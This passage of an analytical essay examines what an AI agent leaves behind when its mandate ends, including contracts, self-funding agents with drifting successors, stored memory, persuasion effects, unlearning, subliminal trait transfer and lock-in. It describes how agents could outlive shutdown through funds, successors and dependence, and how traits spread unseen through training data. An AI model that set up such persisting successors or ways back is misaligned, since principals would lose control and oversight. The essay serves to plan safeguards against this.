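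The essay also describes an "incidence problem", a gap between whatever makes a decision and whatever pays for it. A fine on an A-corp affects the combination of model, code and memory that caused the harm only if that combination still exists and needs the company's money. Arbel and colleagues expect that managers will usually need it, because they cannot run without computing power. A manager on the last day of its mandate may not need it, because it has no further use for the company unless its goals extend beyond its term.

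### Agents that pay for themselves

Some agents have supported themselves without a company. Spore.fun launched in 2024 on a blockchain whose programs run inside secure hardware. According to Hu and Fangting, its agents use large language models, hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to cover their running costs, and breed successors. Such hardware can generate and store an agent's keys so that even the person who launched the agent cannot extract them.

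In a study summarised by Hu and Fangting, some of these agents survived and others died out under market pressure. The agents exploited quirks of the platform, and their descendants began to behave differently from one another. Exposure to social media was enough to make their professed beliefs diverge.

An agent's direct successor may pursue its maker's aims faithfully, but because of that drift, a successor several generations later may be pursuing something else. The original agent would then have less and less influence over what its descendants did, without anyone else gaining control of them. For the firm, an ordering program that had drifted this way could be worse than one that still followed the purchasing agent's target, because the agent's records would no longer help to predict what the program would do.

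Spore.fun provides only limited evidence about agents whose mandates end. Its creators designed the platform for breeding, so its agents were not creating successors to get around a shutdown. The extinctions also show that it is difficult for agents to cover their own costs, particularly when their income depends on people continuing to buy new tokens. But the example shows that language-model agents can hold funds, spend them on their own operation and leave successors behind. The funds, the operation they pay for and the successors would all remain after an agent returned its principal's passwords.

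Such agents still have to get computing power from someone. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copied model without resources is as harmless as DNA in a test tube. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* suggests that sellers of computing power should refuse unregistered customers, but acknowledges that private hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative sellers would leave gaps. An agent with no income would eventually run out of money and stop. If the purchasing agent had left a subagent with $5,000 and running costs of $100 a week, the subagent would stop after 50 weeks, but it could run indefinitely if suppliers paid it a commission of $100 a week.

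## Information that others keep

A subagent stops when its money runs out, but a forecast costs almost nothing to keep. The purchasing agent can return a file of demand forecasts on its last day and still remember every figure in it, and the three suppliers that received the file still have their copies.

Money differs from information because only one party can hold a given dollar. When the agent sends back $310,000, an auditor can check that the firm's balance rose and the agent's fell to zero. Sending back a forecast just gives the firm a copy of something it probably already had, and everyone else who had the forecast still has it. An auditor can't confirm that no other copies exist, so the firm has to rely on promises to delete the information or not to use it.

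Suppose the forecast put the firm's demand at 200 boxes a week. The information could survive in four forms:

- the agent's own memory of the figure;
- a record at the first supplier, which saved the file and whose software copied the figure into a quarterly summary;
- a belief at the second supplier, where a sales manager concluded that the firm was growing and then forgot the file;
- a model at the third supplier, which used the forecasts to train software that predicts its customers' orders.

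Deleting the first supplier's file would leave the other three, and possibly the quarterly summary, untouched. Under the replacement baseline, none of this counts against the agent, but the firm may still want to control it, especially if a competitor could learn something from it. A forecast for March is worth little by April, but a customer list or a production method stays valuable for much longer.

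### What the agent remembers

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier sessions. It classified 435 works by the operations they dealt with, often more than one each. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 66 dealt with forgetting it and 27 with rollback, which means reversing the decisions that a bad record caused. None reported how often recovery from a corrupted record succeeded or what resources it took.

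The search probably didn't cause the imbalance, because most of its rounds deliberately looked for work on deletion, rollback and permissions. Even so, Ding and colleagues describe their counts as estimates for the works they coded, not a census of the field. The share of each year's works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Much of what this research calls forgetting leaves the information stored. A common design gives older memories less weight, so they come up less often, but a relevant query can still retrieve them. When an agent does delete a record, copies may remain in its logs, summaries and cached prompts, and in the numerical representations (embeddings) it uses for search. If the purchasing agent deleted the forecast file, a note it had already written, such as "demand strong, about 200 a week", could survive.

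One remedy is to track how records derive from one another, then withdraw everything derived from a deleted source. Ding and colleagues point out that this needs a complete history of those derivations, which summarising often destroys. In one benchmark they describe, existing systems scored 3% on carrying a change through to the entries that depended on it. Users also may not know what to delete. An audit of 2,050 stored memories from real use found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

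Ding and colleagues also ran a pilot test, in which they put seven memory systems through nine scripted sequences of events. The sequences included deletion requests, withdrawn permissions and instructions from untrusted sources. Fifteen checks tested whether a system did what was required, such as recording a deletion or reporting which permission currently applied. Another 41 tested for leaks and similar violations.

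A reference program that followed the test's own rules passed all 15 of the first group. Three systems that stored the full text of events each passed seven, although they searched that text in different ways. Two systems that reduced events to short facts passed four and three. The one that passed three, a local setup of the Mem0 software package, also brought back a billing address that the user had asked it to delete.

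The full-text systems could usually detect that a value had been deleted, but they did badly at tracking whether a permission was still in force. A former purchasing agent with this kind of memory might recall its mandate in detail but have no record that the mandate has ended.

The pilot was small, and the language models that read the stored text had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues did not test whether adding the missing fields, such as a record of current permissions, would fix the problem. Their results therefore describe these setups and don't show that agent memory has to work this way.

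A system with no memory passed all 41 leak checks and none of the 15 other checks. Wiping the purchasing agent's memory would likewise stop it from leaking the forecasts, but the firm might lose its only list of who else received them. The firm should copy that list first.

### Erasing other people's records

European law already imposes something close to a wind-down duty for personal data. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must delete or return the data when the service ends, as the customer chooses. It must also delete its remaining copies unless the law requires it to keep them. If a developer runs the purchasing agent for the firm, the duty would probably cover the names and messages of the 25 supplier contacts.

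Article 17 gives individuals a right to have an organisation erase their data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the individual asks, the organisation must also tell them who the recipients are.

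Suppose one of the 25 contacts changes jobs and asks the firm to erase her details, which the agent had passed to the warehousing company. If a ground for erasure applies, the firm must delete them and notify the warehousing company. Article 19 does not require the recipient to delete anything, so the warehousing company would have to work out whether it has its own reason to keep them. The firm also cannot notify recipients it doesn't know about, so it may be unable to meet this duty if the agent kept no log of its disclosures.

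These rules do not cover the forecasts, because a company's demand for boxes is not personal data, so the firm depends mainly on its contracts. Confidentiality agreements often require the other side to return or destroy information on request and to certify that it has done so, though many exempt routine backups. If the agent sent the forecasts without such terms, the firm may have little to enforce. It could easily have avoided this by attaching confidentiality terms to every forecast. Once the agent has left, the suppliers have no reason to agree to them.

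### How long changed beliefs last

No contract can require the second supplier's sales manager to stop believing that the firm is growing. How much this matters depends on how long the belief lasts, and experiments on persuasion by AI systems have found very different durations.

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported much less persistence for hypothetical party preferences. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, and the effect was 0.8% a week after the conversations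 with AI.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three later and much larger experiments on British political issues. In these, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after one month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

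The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), whose paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations (median 10). The AI systems' average effect had dropped from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4.

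Two shorter studies found no such fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a moderate increase in intellectual humility was just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the changes persisted after 14 to 16 days, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. Both follow-ups were too short to conflict with a decline over ten months.

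The gap between the conspiracy study and the political ones is harder to explain. People may hear about immigration or taxes every week from sources that push them back towards their old views, but hear anything new about a conspiracy theory much less often. No experiment has tested this directly. If this explanation is right, the sales manager's belief should be among the shorter-lived, because the firm's actual orders will contradict it within weeks. A belief that the firm's new buyer is unreliable could last longer if it leads the manager to avoid dealing with her.

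The effects of acting on a belief can also outlast the belief. In one of the 2026 experiments, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on new donations, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, if the second supplier bought a $50,000 machine to serve a growing customer, it would still own the machine after its manager changed his mind.

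### Why a correction is not an undo button

The firm could write to the second supplier and withdraw the forecast, but withdrawing a claim doesn't fully remove its influence. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they explained the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire, which suggests that the firm should send the supplier a new forecast when it withdraws the old one.

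Timing creates a separate problem, because the original effect fades while the firm decides what to do. If someone's agreement with a statement is 40 out of 100 and an AI conversation has the average effect from the 2026 study, agreement rises to about 53, then drifts back to about 42 over ten months. A correction of equal strength on the first day would return it to 40, but the same correction after ten months would push it down to about 29. The correction would presumably fade too, so the person might eventually end up near 40, but only after months of error in the opposite direction. Nobody can choose the right strength without knowing the original belief, and few people keep a record of what they used to think.

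A correction may also have to cover many claims. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o told to emphasise information made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A correction would have to address only the false claims, since someone persuaded by a good argument has no reason to change their mind back.

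Even a perfect correction adds new information. The supplier would learn that the firm withdraws its forecasts, and might trust the next one less.

### Deleting a model

The third supplier's software no longer needs the forecast file, because training has already adjusted the software to the file's figures. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with this problem in cases about improperly obtained data by ordering companies to delete both the data and the models trained on it.

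One such case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It combined millions of face images from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses.

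Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It also had to delete the facial data of users who had not expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, with users' images. An order that covered only the photos would have let the company keep these models and algorithms, the most valuable thing it had made from them. In a 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC went further and required the company to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms they had built from them.

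These orders followed allegations that companies had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. The third supplier received its forecasts from the firm's own agent, so the FTC would have no obvious reason to intervene. The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that regulators could order the deletion of a model whose developer had unlawfully processed personal data, but forecasts about boxes are not personal data, so they would also fall outside that opinion.

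Deleting a large model to remove a small part of its training data is expensive. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data while keeping the rest of the model. The dependable method is to retrain the model without that data. Developers can reduce the retraining by dividing the data into groups and training a separate component on each, so that they need to retrain only the component that used the data, but they must plan this before training starts. The third supplier's software might be a small statistical model, in which case full retraining could take minutes.

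With large language models, developers usually adjust the finished model instead, and the evidence on these methods is discouraging. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the models still held about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models to 4-bit precision, a routine way to save memory, that figure rose to 83%. The methods had apparently changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid much of the change.

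Ding and colleagues review further difficulties with unlearning. Rephrasing a question can recover a supposedly forgotten idea. When a developer trains a model in several stages, the effect of removing data depends on the order of the stages, so matching a fresh training run requires the full training history. A dishonest provider can keep the data and still pass some of the tests meant to verify its removal. Unlearning changes a model's weights but not the files or search indexes that an agent consults. For now, a firm should treat unlearning as a way to make information harder to extract, and should insist on retraining where it needs the information removed.

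### Traits that pass through numbers

A model might retain facts from its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also acquire another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to those preferences.

In the basic experiment, researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than properly formatted numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when they replaced the numbers with computer code or written reasoning, and when they replaced the favourite animal with misaligned behaviour.

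van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per student and confirmed the main result. They also extended it to politicians. In the most dramatic case, a control student based on the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Inspecting the data would probably not have warned anyone. When they trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing.

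The experiments suggest that the purchasing agent usually wouldn't pass its habits to a supplier's software through a column of forecasts, because the effect depends on several conditions.

The teacher and student generally need to be closely related. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that a student moves towards its teacher when both started from the same initial weights, and found no transfer between models that had started separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They worked with small models and counted the training runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. It happened in 19% of runs when the two had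 different starting weights and a different order of training data, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Other studies have also found that the effect weakens or vanishes between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer across models than within one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for cats, dogs or tigers. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no effect in Ministral, even though the teacher and student shared a model.

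Transfer also depends on how the model is trained. Many developers adapt a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that it was typically absent under full retraining, but they could induce it by penalising changes to the model, and more data strengthened it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full retraining in one small model, so LoRA makes the effect more likely but is not essential.

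Transfer can also depend on the wording around a question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those it had seen in training. Without instructions, it named wolves in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

Complicated aims may be harder to transmit than a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method of giving the teacher its preference in a prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. That method failed for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans", and the paper proposes a stronger one. A disposition to sign long contracts seems closer to that statement than to a love of owls.

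The third supplier's software is therefore a poor candidate. It is probably not a language model, let alone the same one as the purchasing agent, and a year of weekly forecasts for 40 products comes to only 2,080 figures. The firm runs a greater risk if it trains a cheaper successor to imitate the old agent, perhaps starting from the same base model. In one common form of this training, the successor writes text and learns from the probabilities that the old agent assigns to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that with this method, a few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

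The firm could check for this as the researchers did, by training a second successor on the output of an unmodified copy of the model and comparing how the two behave. If the first successor signs 36-month contracts noticeably more often, it has probably picked up the old agent's habits. The firm would find only the habits that somebody thinks to test for, and it could not tell a hidden signal from imitation if the training data included the contracts.

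## Systems and people that have come to depend on the agent

Dependence on an agent is the cost and time needed to do without it. Suppose a firm's ordering system calls an agent's service at 40 points in its code. However well the firm trains a successor, those calls will continue until someone changes the code. If each point takes an engineer 6 hours, the whole job takes 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, and costs $24,000 at $100 an hour. Testing the new connections and relearning how to buy supplies would add to that.

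Cost and time matter separately. The firm can probably afford $24,000, but its shelves may be empty long before the six weeks end. Three engineers could finish in two weeks for the same money if they didn't get in each other's way. An ordinary buyer would have connected to the system at only 10 points, so under the replacement baseline 180 of the 240 hours count against the agent.

Those hours measure technical dependence, which lies in code, interfaces and data formats. Engineers can find most of it by searching the firm's software. Lost skills are harder to detect, because staff who have stopped buying supplies may not notice what they have forgotten until they have to do it again.

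Some knowledge may exist only in the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults for an agent's later actions. For example, the purchasing agent may have learned in month 2 that one packing machine jams on thin cardboard, and specified thicker boxes ever since. A successor without that memory could order the wrong boxes even if it were connected at all 40 points.

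### How the cost of leaving becomes influence

Suppose a vendor supplies the purchasing agent for $5,000 a month and a competitor offers an equally good one for $4,000. Over a 12-month renewal, switching would save $12,000 in fees but cost $24,000 in engineering, so the firm renews the old agent's mandate. The vendor could raise its price to just under $6,000 without losing the firm. The switching cost resembles a contractual exit fee, though neither side agreed to one. If leaving costs S and the firm looks n months ahead, the vendor can charge up to S/n a month more than an equally good competitor. Here that is $2,000 a month if the firm looks 12 months ahead, or about $670 a month if it looks 36 months ahead.

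The vendor could also ask for something other than money, such as wider rights to use the firm's data or a mandate with fewer limits. The agent holds no credentials while the firm makes up its mind, but renewal gives it new ones, so dependence can be a way back in even if nothing in the ordering system fails. (Attachment brought GPT-4o back in a similar way, but a firm can depend on an agent that nobody there likes.)

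When the agent is a vendor's product, the vendor collects the extra money and also designs the interface that makes the agent hard to replace. Neither the agent nor the vendor has to plan this. The vendor's engineers might choose their own data format because it was quicker to build. Paul Klemperer and other economists who study switching costs have shown that competition can return some of the gain to customers in advance, because vendors who expect to keep their customers may offer low introductory prices to win them. If the firm had built the agent itself from a freely available model, no vendor would collect the extra money, but the 240 hours of work would remain.

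### Eleven lines of code

A component that is trivial to replace can still cause a great deal of trouble when it disappears. npm is a public registry from which developers download packages of reusable JavaScript code. One package, left-pad, used 11 lines of code to add characters to the start of a piece of text. On 22 March 2016 its author, Azer Koçulu, removed it and 272 other packages after a dispute over the name of one of them. Hundreds of requests a minute then began to fail, according to npm, the company that ran the registry.

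*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) reports that the removal of left-pad broke more than 5,000 packages, over 2% of the registry at the time. Some maintainers did not know that their packages relied on it. Meta's React, a popular package for building web pages, also broke, although *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) notes that it used left-pad only through other packages.

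Another developer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but many projects kept failing because the replacement was version 1.0.0 and a package in their chain of dependencies specifically required version 0.0.3. npm had to restore the original from a backup, and the disruption lasted two and a half hours. Similarly, a successor that buys supplies well won't help if the 40 points still call the old agent's address or expect replies in the exact format it used. If the firm controls that address, it can at least redirect the calls.

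The 40 points may also be an undercount, because systems can depend on the agent indirectly. In the firm, a finance program that never calls the purchasing agent might still take its figures from the ordering system. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that installing an average npm package in 2018 meant implicitly trusting about 80 others. One study, cited in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024), reported that removing a single trivial package can affect about 29% of the registry. Software that an agent publishes can also spread beyond its principal. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a package published by its model had run on 15 outside systems.

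After the left-pad incident, npm stopped authors from removing a version more than 24 hours old if that would break other people's installations. Authors could transfer ownership instead. npm's current policy lets authors withdraw a new package within 72 hours only if no other package in the registry depends on it. For older packages, npm (2020) also requires a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.

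These rules treat a clean removal as a possible harm. If the purchasing agent spent its last day deleting everything it had built, it could do the same kind of damage that Koçulu did. But the rules restrict only authors, and the dependence remains. In January 2018, the registry's own systems made 106 packages unavailable, most for about half an hour (npm, 2018).

### Code written by AI agents

Restoring left-pad required only a backup, because anyone could understand its 11 lines. A much larger program may need constant repairs by people who understand its code. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is a recent test of whether people can maintain code that AI agents wrote. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to convert it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

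Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days under one engineer, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. One agent translated each file, and at least two others, which could not see its reasoning, looked for mistakes. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and many failing tests until the existing test suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but the change added about a million lines, and he relied heavily on checking that the reviewing agents were catching errors.

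Liu (2026), a software blogger, argued that nobody should run production code they don't understand, because they won't know where to look when a bug appears. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected that the old version had passed the same tests and still had many bugs, so passing them could not show that a million unreviewed lines were reliable. Sumner works for Anthropic and Kelley created Zig, so both have a stake in the dispute.

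The port introduced bugs that the tests missed. By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 of them. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that always runs in Zig but Rust removes from finished releases, so the program worked for its developers and failed for some users. Bun 1.4, the first release in Rust, followed in August. Sumner's post *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) reports fixes for 202 more issues by 4 September. The code can evidently still be changed, although the number of fixes doesn't show how hard they were or how many new bugs they introduced.

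But Bun's automated testing still sends Claude any bug it finds in code that reads files, and Claude proposes a fix for people to review. The engineers also started with an advantage, because the agents kept the structure of the Zig program the team already knew. Sumner argues that anyone who understood that version can understand the Rust one. If an agent designed a system from scratch, nobody would start with that knowledge. A better test of dependence would ask engineers to fix unfamiliar bugs without Claude and record how long they took. Neither Sumner nor his critics report such a trial.

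The port may also be evidence that dependence is becoming easier to escape. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who observed that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't. Hashimoto thought Bun could move to almost any other language in a week or two. In another post, Willison describes a company that had just used agents to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in a shared framework. The company reasoned that it could always port them back if the decision turned out to be wrong.

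At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, rewriting the code at 40 points might cost the firm very little. But Bun had its full source code and a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could be run on both the old and new versions. The firm would need something similar that specifies what each of the 40 points is supposed to do. It would also still need a capable agent, though not necessarily this one.

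### Skills that people stop using

Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies provide some evidence on how people perform without their tools. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and the AI system marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before each centre introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after.

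Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the first period (795 procedures) and 22.4% in the second (648 procedures). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured. But they hadn't assigned colonoscopies to the two periods at random, so seasonal differences or a change in the patients could explain some of it. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

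*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
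| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Six doctors found polyps less often in the last period than in the first, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But the Norwegian study could have missed a modest lasting decline, because some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye, and the study did not count adenomas directly.

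The Norwegian study more closely resembles the end of a mandate, because the AI was no longer in use. But its doctors had done every colonoscopy themselves, and the AI had only pointed things out. The firm's staff, by contrast, may not have negotiated with a supplier for 12 months, and the people who used to do it may have left. If the firm needs to retrain two buyers for 80 hours each, the total rises from 240 hours to 400.

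### Planning the exit before it is needed

Banks have to prepare for their own failure. In the US, the largest banks regularly submit resolution plans, often called living wills, which describe how they could go through bankruptcy without badly damaging the financial system. In the EU, public authorities write the plans with information from the banks. EU law requires the plans to identify critical functions, meaning activities whose interruption would probably disrupt essential services or financial stability. A particularly important factor is whether other institutions could take over the activity, so a bank's payment accounts may be critical even if its advice on mergers is not.

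The firm could sort its 40 points the same way. If a failure at any of five would stop production and a failure at any of the other 35 would only be inconvenient, the urgent work would take 30 hours instead of 240.

Evidence that plans for handling a bank's failure work is mixed. In April 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five large banks. One of them, Wells Fargo, failed to fix all the problems in time, and regulators restricted its expansion until it did. The reviews therefore improved at least the written plans. But when Credit Suisse was close to failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside their plan and arranged for UBS to take over the bank. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the planning had given the Swiss an alternative they could have carried out, but since they didn't use it, whether it would have worked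 is unproven.

EU rules for technology suppliers are closer to the firm's situation. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. The firms must identify alternatives, write transition plans and test them sufficiently. Their contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running. The rules are too recent for there to be much evidence of how well they work.

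The British bank TSB showed why the testing matters when it left the computer system it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, in April 2018. It had prepared for years, but many customers lost access to their accounts, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

The EU's Data Act covers cloud and similar services for customers in every industry, and has applied since September 2025. A supplier can generally require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch, and must then complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. The supplier must let the customer take the customer's data, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching.

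The Data Act's switching rules would probably apply to the purchasing agent if it runs on its vendor's servers. They would remove the vendor's own charges, but the firm's engineers would still have 240 hours of work. The vendor can also withhold data that would reveal its trade secrets, so it and the firm might disagree over whether the firm may take what the agent learned about thick cardboard. It is too early to say whether the Act has made switching more common. In Britain, the competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year.

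### When substitution stays practical

An obvious objection is that every useful tool creates dependence. The firm would suffer far more without electricity than without its purchasing agent, yet nobody thinks it should go back to candles. This is right as far as it goes, and a large number of hours is no proof that the agent did anything wrong. But depending on a function is different from depending on one particular supplier of it. In many countries, a firm can change its electricity supplier without touching a wire, because every supplier delivers the same current through the same sockets. (Everyone still needs the same local grid, which is one reason governments regulate what it charges.)

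Replacing the agent is practical if the firm can do it before the agent's absence causes serious damage. If the warehouse holds three weeks of stock, the firm could assign three engineers who can finish a replacement in two weeks, but one engineer who needs six weeks would be too slow. Staff might also place urgent orders by telephone while the engineers work on replacing the rest of what the agent did.

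Keeping the agent practical to replace takes work, which isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the firm spends 40 hours building a single adapter, its own software that translates between the agent and all 40 points. Replacing the agent then takes 30 hours instead of 240, a saving of 210. If the adapter takes little work to run, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of replacing the agent exceeds 40/210, or about 19%. The chance is probably higher than that for an agent with a 12-month mandate.

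An adapter does not help staff keep their purchasing skills. The firm could have them buy the supplies themselves one day a month, which would keep them in practice and reveal instructions that exist only in the agent's memory. It might reasonably skip this if several vendors offer good purchasing agents, since another agent could take over the work. But it should check whether those agents use the same underlying model as the original, because an outage of that model would stop them all.

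## What a wind-down duty could require

A careful firm can plan for an agent's departure without any legal duty to do so. A wind-down duty would make some of that planning compulsory, either for the firm or for the vendor that supplies the agent. It could draw on six requirements:

- disclose: give the principal a list of what the agent leaves behind;
- end: stop the thing itself, for example by cancelling a contract or switching off a subagent;
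- transfer: put it under the principal's control;
- cut the tie: leave it in place, but remove the agent's means of directing it or using it to return;
- compensate: pay for what nobody can undo;
- prevent: limit what the agent may create in the first place.

| | Disclose | End | Transfer | Cut the tie | Compensate | Prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Works: a register can hold terms and dates | In part: the supplier must agree or receive damages | In part: the firm is already the buyer, so only paperwork moves | Works, unless a clause names the agent | Works: the cost is in dollars | Works: the mandate can cap their length |
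| Relationships and reputation | In part: a list shows contacts, not loyalties | Fails: nobody can make a supplier forget | In part: some suppliers accept the new buyer | In part: the agent stops acting as buyer, but opinions stay | In part: loyalty is hard to price | In part: the firm can own the mailbox, but trust still grows |
| Subagents and companies | In part: the agent may omit some | Works if someone can stop or dissolve them | Works if someone holds the keys or shares | In part: an independent successor keeps its old target | In part: an empty company cannot pay | Works: the firm can approve each one and set an expiry date |
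| Information | In part: a log may stop at the first recipient | In part: deletion removes files but not beliefs | Fails: others keep their copies | In part: the agent can erase its own memory | In part: losses are hard to prove | Works: the agent can share less, on confidential terms |
| Dependence | In part: a search finds code but not lost skills | Fails: stopping the service causes the harm | In part: code moves, but skills need practice | In part: safe only once a replacement works | Works: retraining and engineering have a price | Works: adapters and practice keep replacement cheap |

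Prevention does best because it applies before other people have come to rely on anything, but it has a cost. Suppose the firm had forbidden contracts that ran past the end of the mandate, and the supplier had charged 5% more for a six-month deal. The firm would have paid an extra $6,000 and owed nothing after month 12. It would also have had to buy its supplies for month 13 at whatever the price was by then. (Caretaker conventions limit this cost by applying only to a government's last weeks.)

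The firm needs disclosure because it can't stop a subagent or cancel a contract it doesn't know about, though disclosure alone changes nothing. Disclosure takes little effort if the agent records each commitment when it makes it. A list the agent compiles on its last day is likely to be worse, as Luna's lost attendance policy suggests.

Disconnecting a subagent from its parent agent is enough only if the subagent still needs instructions. The purchasing agent's stock-ordering subagent has its own target, so the firm has to switch it off, or take it over and choose a target itself.

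The firm also has to do these things in a sensible order. It should copy the list of who received the forecasts before it wipes the agent's memory, and have a replacement working before it switches off the agent's service.

### Three standards

The requirements are only tools. A duty also needs a standard for deciding how much the agent or its vendor must do with them.

Restoration returns the world to its baseline. Severance ends the agent's ongoing steering and removes its ways to regain access, but leaves existing results in place. Denial of gains removes advantages that the agent or its vendor wrongly obtained.

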